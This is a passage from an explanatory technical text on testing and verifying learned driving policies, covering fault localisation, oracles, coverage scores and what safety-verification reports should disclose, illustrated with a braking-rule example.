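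Finding a bug therefore doesn't reveal which decision was wrong. Jain and colleagues look for the fault, which is the decision that takes the car from a state where it can still avoid a crash to one where it can't. On the strip, a car at speed 4 with 12 free cells first holds its speed, which leaves 8 free cells, enough to stop. It then holds its speed again and can no longer avoid the crash, so the second decision is the fault. The 80 bugs on the strip come from only 27 faults, so a list of faults is shorter and more useful than a list of crashes.

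A policy that never makes such a decision avoids collisions from every state where they are avoidable, because it never leaves those states. The same reasoning fails for reaching the goal. Steinmetz and colleagues describe two states that are each one step from the goal, and a policy that moves from each to the other. Either move could be part of a successful plan, since it leaves the goal one step away, but the policy alternates between the two states forever. Checking whether a policy reaches the goal therefore requires looking at whole runs.

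Jain and colleagues also measure how many decisions would have to change to avoid a crash. From speed 4 with 8 free cells, one change is enough, because after braking once the car is in a state that the rule handles safely. From speed 5 with 12 free cells it takes two changes, and from speed 8 with 28 free cells it takes four. A crash that takes several changes to avoid probably reflects a general weakness in the policy, in this case that the rule's threshold grows too slowly with speed.

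### When chance is involved

Jain and colleagues count a state as avoidable only if some policy can rule out a crash with certainty. This is too strict when rare events can cause a crash under any policy. For example, on the strip with brakes that can fail without limit, only the states at rest are avoidable. A crash from a moving start would then never be the policy's fault, however recklessly it drove, while any decision to move off from rest would count as a fault.

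The general definition by Steinmetz and colleagues avoids this problem because the value can also be a probability. In the earlier example with brakes that fail 10% of the time, a car at speed 1 with one free cell can keep its crash probability to 1%. A policy that waits until the last cell before braking raises it to 10%, so the policy is responsible for nine percentage points of the risk. This measure seems better for driving, where some risk always remains, although it requires known probabilities and more computation.

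### The cost of deciding whether a crash was avoidable

To confirm a bug, a program has to show that a better policy exists, which can be as hard as solving the driving task itself. Steinmetz and colleagues point out that this is a problem because people train neural networks mainly for tasks on which conventional planning is infeasible.

However, avoiding a crash is often easier than reaching a goal efficiently. Jain and colleagues use a depth-first search called TarjanSafe, which tries an action, follows all its possible outcomes, and backtracks if one of them leads to an unavoidable crash. The search succeeds when it finds a loop in which the car can stay forever without crashing. On the strip, the search could start from speed 4 with 8 free cells, brake four times, and find that a car at rest can remain at rest. Proving that a crash is unavoidable usually takes longer, because the search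 has to rule out every alternative.

The test problems included following a car and driving a truck along a line without passing either end. The truck changes its speed by one unit at a time, as on the strip, but its accelerations can fail. With a limit of 30 minutes and 12 gigabytes per state, the search decided almost all states within a fraction of a second. Value iteration, a standard method that builds the full state space first, almost always ran out of memory. When the program analysed whole crash paths, it found at least one faulty decision in 86% of them, and nearly always exactly one.

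These times depend on the problem. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) gives a case in which TarjanSafe follows every path through a series of layers. With 30 layers, there are only 62 states but more than a billion paths. Calculating backward from the unsafe states, as was done for the strip, takes time at most proportional to the size of the model, but in practice there are often too many unsafe states to work through.

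Schmalz and Jain propose an algorithm that changes as few of a given policy's decisions as possible to make it safe. It was about as fast as TarjanSafe on the earlier test problems and far faster on a version of the game Flappy Bird. In the worst case, its running time is polynomial in the number of states rather than exponential. Polynomial time can still be too slow for a detailed traffic model, which has a huge number of states.

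### Test oracles

A test oracle is a quicker check that confirms some bugs but may miss others. One approach compares the policy's behaviour in two related states, and Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, generate such pairs automatically. If the policy does worse from the easier state, that state must be a bug. For example, at speed 4 the braking rule is safe with 7 free cells but crashes with 8. The actions it takes with 7 would also work with 8, so we know the crash is avoidable without searching for another policy.

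Another approach uses the intermediate versions of a network that training produces anyway. In *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann (2026) run some of these versions from the state in which the final policy failed. If one succeeds, the failure was avoidable. Their program can also switch between versions partway through a run, so it may find a solution that no single version finds.

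This approach was combined with earlier oracles and tested on planning puzzles rather than driving tasks. Together they confirmed 99% of the failing states as bugs in a transport problem, 75% in a block-stacking problem and 3% in a problem about preparing snacks. Every move in block stacking can be undone, so every failure there is a bug, and the oracles missed a quarter of them. A failure that an oracle can't confirm as a bug may therefore still be the policy's fault.

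Steinmetz and colleagues proved that optimistic estimates of what the best policy could achieve don't help to confirm a bug. Confirming one requires finding an alternative that actually does better. Optimistic estimates can, however, rule out a bug. For example, an empty drivable area shows that a crash with a fixed obstacle was unavoidable. When neither method succeeds, the crash should be listed as unclassified.

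Separating failures from solvable and unsolvable start states matters most in tasks where mistakes can't be undone. Steinmetz and colleagues generated test states by random walks and discarded those easily recognised as unsolvable. Of the remaining states from which the policy failed, on average only 1.1% were solvable in a block-stacking puzzle with dead ends, and 4.6% in a floor-painting puzzle. A car going too fast near a wall can't recover either, so random start states for driving could also produce many failures that reveal nothing about the policy.

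### Coverage scores

A yes-or-no result can make very different policies look alike. Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) note in *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* that one network may have a small unsafe region around a single counterexample while another has violations in many places. A report can instead give the share of start states from which the policy is safe, but this share depends on which start states are counted in the total.

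The braking rule is safe from 151 of 315 states, or 47.9%. A perfect policy would score only 73.3% on this measure, because the remaining states are unavoidable. It is better to judge the rule on the 231 avoidable states, where it scores 65.4% and a perfect policy would score 100%. The aircraft study that proved 90.3% of its start set safe has the same problem, because that set also contained some unavoidable states.

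Even when the start set is restricted to avoidable states, the coverage score depends on the range of speeds chosen. If the strip allowed speeds only up to 4, there would be 165 avoidable states, and the same rule would score 91.5%. With speeds up to 3, it would score 100%. Two coverage scores are comparable only if they use the same start set and model.

A policy that always brakes would score 100% on the 231 avoidable states, but the car would never move again after its first stop. A coverage score for safety therefore needs a second figure showing how often the car reaches its goal.

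How often each start state occurs also matters, as it does for average crash probabilities, but the score of 65.4% does not take this into account. Under the braking rule, a car that enters the strip at speed 5 on one trip in 100, and otherwise at speed 3 or less with enough room to stop, crashes on 1% of its trips. If it always enters at speed 5, it crashes on every trip.

Recorded traffic can help estimate how often each state occurs, but as Marzari and colleagues stress in their survey, a learned policy influences which states it encounters. A network that follows other cars more closely than human drivers do will encounter dangerous gaps more often than they occur in the recordings. The survey describes tools that compute the whole set of inputs for which a network chooses an unsafe action. Developers can then estimate the set's size or probability, though the tools examine only single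 decisions. For one aircraft collision-avoidance network, an exact calculation took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate one found 90.8% of the set in 12.8 seconds.

### What a "safe" result leaves out

The proof covers only the 136 slower states on the strip. At speed 4, the rule fails from almost half of the avoidable states, and a reader could not learn this from the result.

A safety proof is empty if no state satisfies the start condition. For example, the start condition might be all avoidable states with a speed of at least 5 and fewer than 10 free cells. No such states exist, because a car at speed 5 already needs 10 cells to stop, so every policy counts as "safe". An easy safeguard is to have the program print a state that satisfies the start condition.

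A start set that contains only easy states is harder to notice than an empty one. Under the braking rule, a car that starts at rest stays at rest, so a proof for those 35 states is correct but does not test braking. The cruise control task has a milder version of this problem, since a controller that ignored the car in front would also pass. Developers can detect such cases by running the same check on a deliberately bad policy. A policy that never brakes passes when the start set contains only states at rest but fails with the 136 slower states, so the larger set does test braking.

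A sample of start states, like the 1,000 that Vinzent and Hoffmann used, can also miss unsafe ones. If a program draws 1,000 start states independently from a region and proves the policy safe from each one, we can be 95% confident that the policy is unsafe from at most about 0.3% of the region. In a Racetrack model with 50,820 states, that could be about 150 unsafe start states, and they may lie close together, for example at the entrance to one bend.

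Policy predicate abstraction narrows this gap. If the search from the groups containing the sampled states reaches no unsafe state, the proof holds for every state in those groups, including unsampled ones. A report on such a proof should therefore describe the groups as well as the sample. If the start condition is a formula instead, the proof covers the whole region the formula describes.

Finally, the model may be wrong. Suppose the car's distance sensor always reports one free cell too many, so the braking rule reacts late. Of the 136 start states with a proof, 10 then lead to a crash. For example, a car at speed 3 with 5 free cells measures 6, holds its speed for one more move and can no longer stop. Real sensors can make much larger errors. Reflective surfaces caused such errors in the racing-car trials, where even verified networks crashed.

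In *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, Gupta and Hwang (2020) account for errors in the learned vehicle model. They learn the model from data, measure its errors on held-out data, and derive a range for the error in each state variable. The analysis then assumes the worst-case error within this range at every moment. This is much better than trusting the learned model, but the range is an estimate. If the held-out data contain no icy roads, the real error on ice may lie outside it.

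### Broad and solvable start sets

A broad start set, such as all 315 states of the strip, has the advantage of showing how the policy depends on earlier decisions, whether made by another driver, a different program or the policy itself. Suppose one program controls the car until it enters the strip and the braking rule then takes over. The 84 unavoidable states mean that the first program must not hand over a car at speed v with fewer than v(v − 1)/2 free cells. The 80 policy faults show that this isn't enough for this braking rule, but that limiting the speed at handover to 3 would be.

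Verifying from only solvable or avoidable states would hide the requirement on the first program. A team that used only the 231 avoidable states could improve the rule until it passed, and the car could still crash regularly because it entered the strip too fast.

If every start state is solvable, the policy could have prevented any crash that occurs, so developers can use each genuine counterexample to improve it. Comparisons between policies also become fairer, because no policy is penalized for situations in which none could succeed. However, as explained earlier, a mistake in working out which states are solvable can easily go unnoticed.

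Where the computation allows it, it is best to check the broad start set and sort the counterexamples afterwards. This gives the information that either start set would provide, and mistakes in the sorting remain visible because every crash stays on the list. If a policy fails such a check, Gupta and Hwang's program searches backward from the unsafe set to find the start states that lead there and removes them from the start set. The policy can then be used from the remaining states, but only if someone can enforce the restriction. This is easy for a shuttle that always departs from rest and hard for a car that takes over from a human at any moment.

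If there is time for only one narrower check, which one to run depends on who will use the result. Developers comparing two networks need a check limited to avoidable or solvable start states. An operator deciding whether to put a car on the road needs one that covers every state in which the policy may have to take control, even if no policy could succeed from some of them.

### What a report should disclose

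Readers can interpret a result correctly only if the report contains at least the following:

- **The start set.** The report should give the formula or the sampling method, the number of states or the size of the region, and a few example states. It should also say whether anyone narrowed the set after an earlier attempt failed.
- **The test for avoidable or solvable states.** If the start set contains only such states, readers need to know how the authors identified them, and whether they used the same vehicle model, collision test and reaction time as in the main check.
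- **The unsafe set and the time limit.** This includes the vehicle's outline, any safety margin, and whether the program checked for contact between steps.
- **The model and its known errors.** The report should state what other road users may do, how the sensors behave, and what evidence supports the assumed limits on errors.
- **What exactly was verified.** Readers need to know whether the proof covers the network alone or the network together with a safety layer or a filter for impossible actions.
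- **The full counts.** For the braking rule with all states as the start set, these would be 151 states proven safe, 80 policy faults, 84 unavoidable crashes and no undecided cases. A percentage without these counts is hard to interpret.
- **The limits of the search.** Readers should learn how much time and memory the program had, and whether it stopped at the first counterexample.
- **A comparison with a bad policy.** If a policy that never brakes also passes, the check was too easy.
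- **The replayable counterexamples.** For each policy fault, the report should give the start state, the path and, if known, the decision after which the crash became unavoidable.
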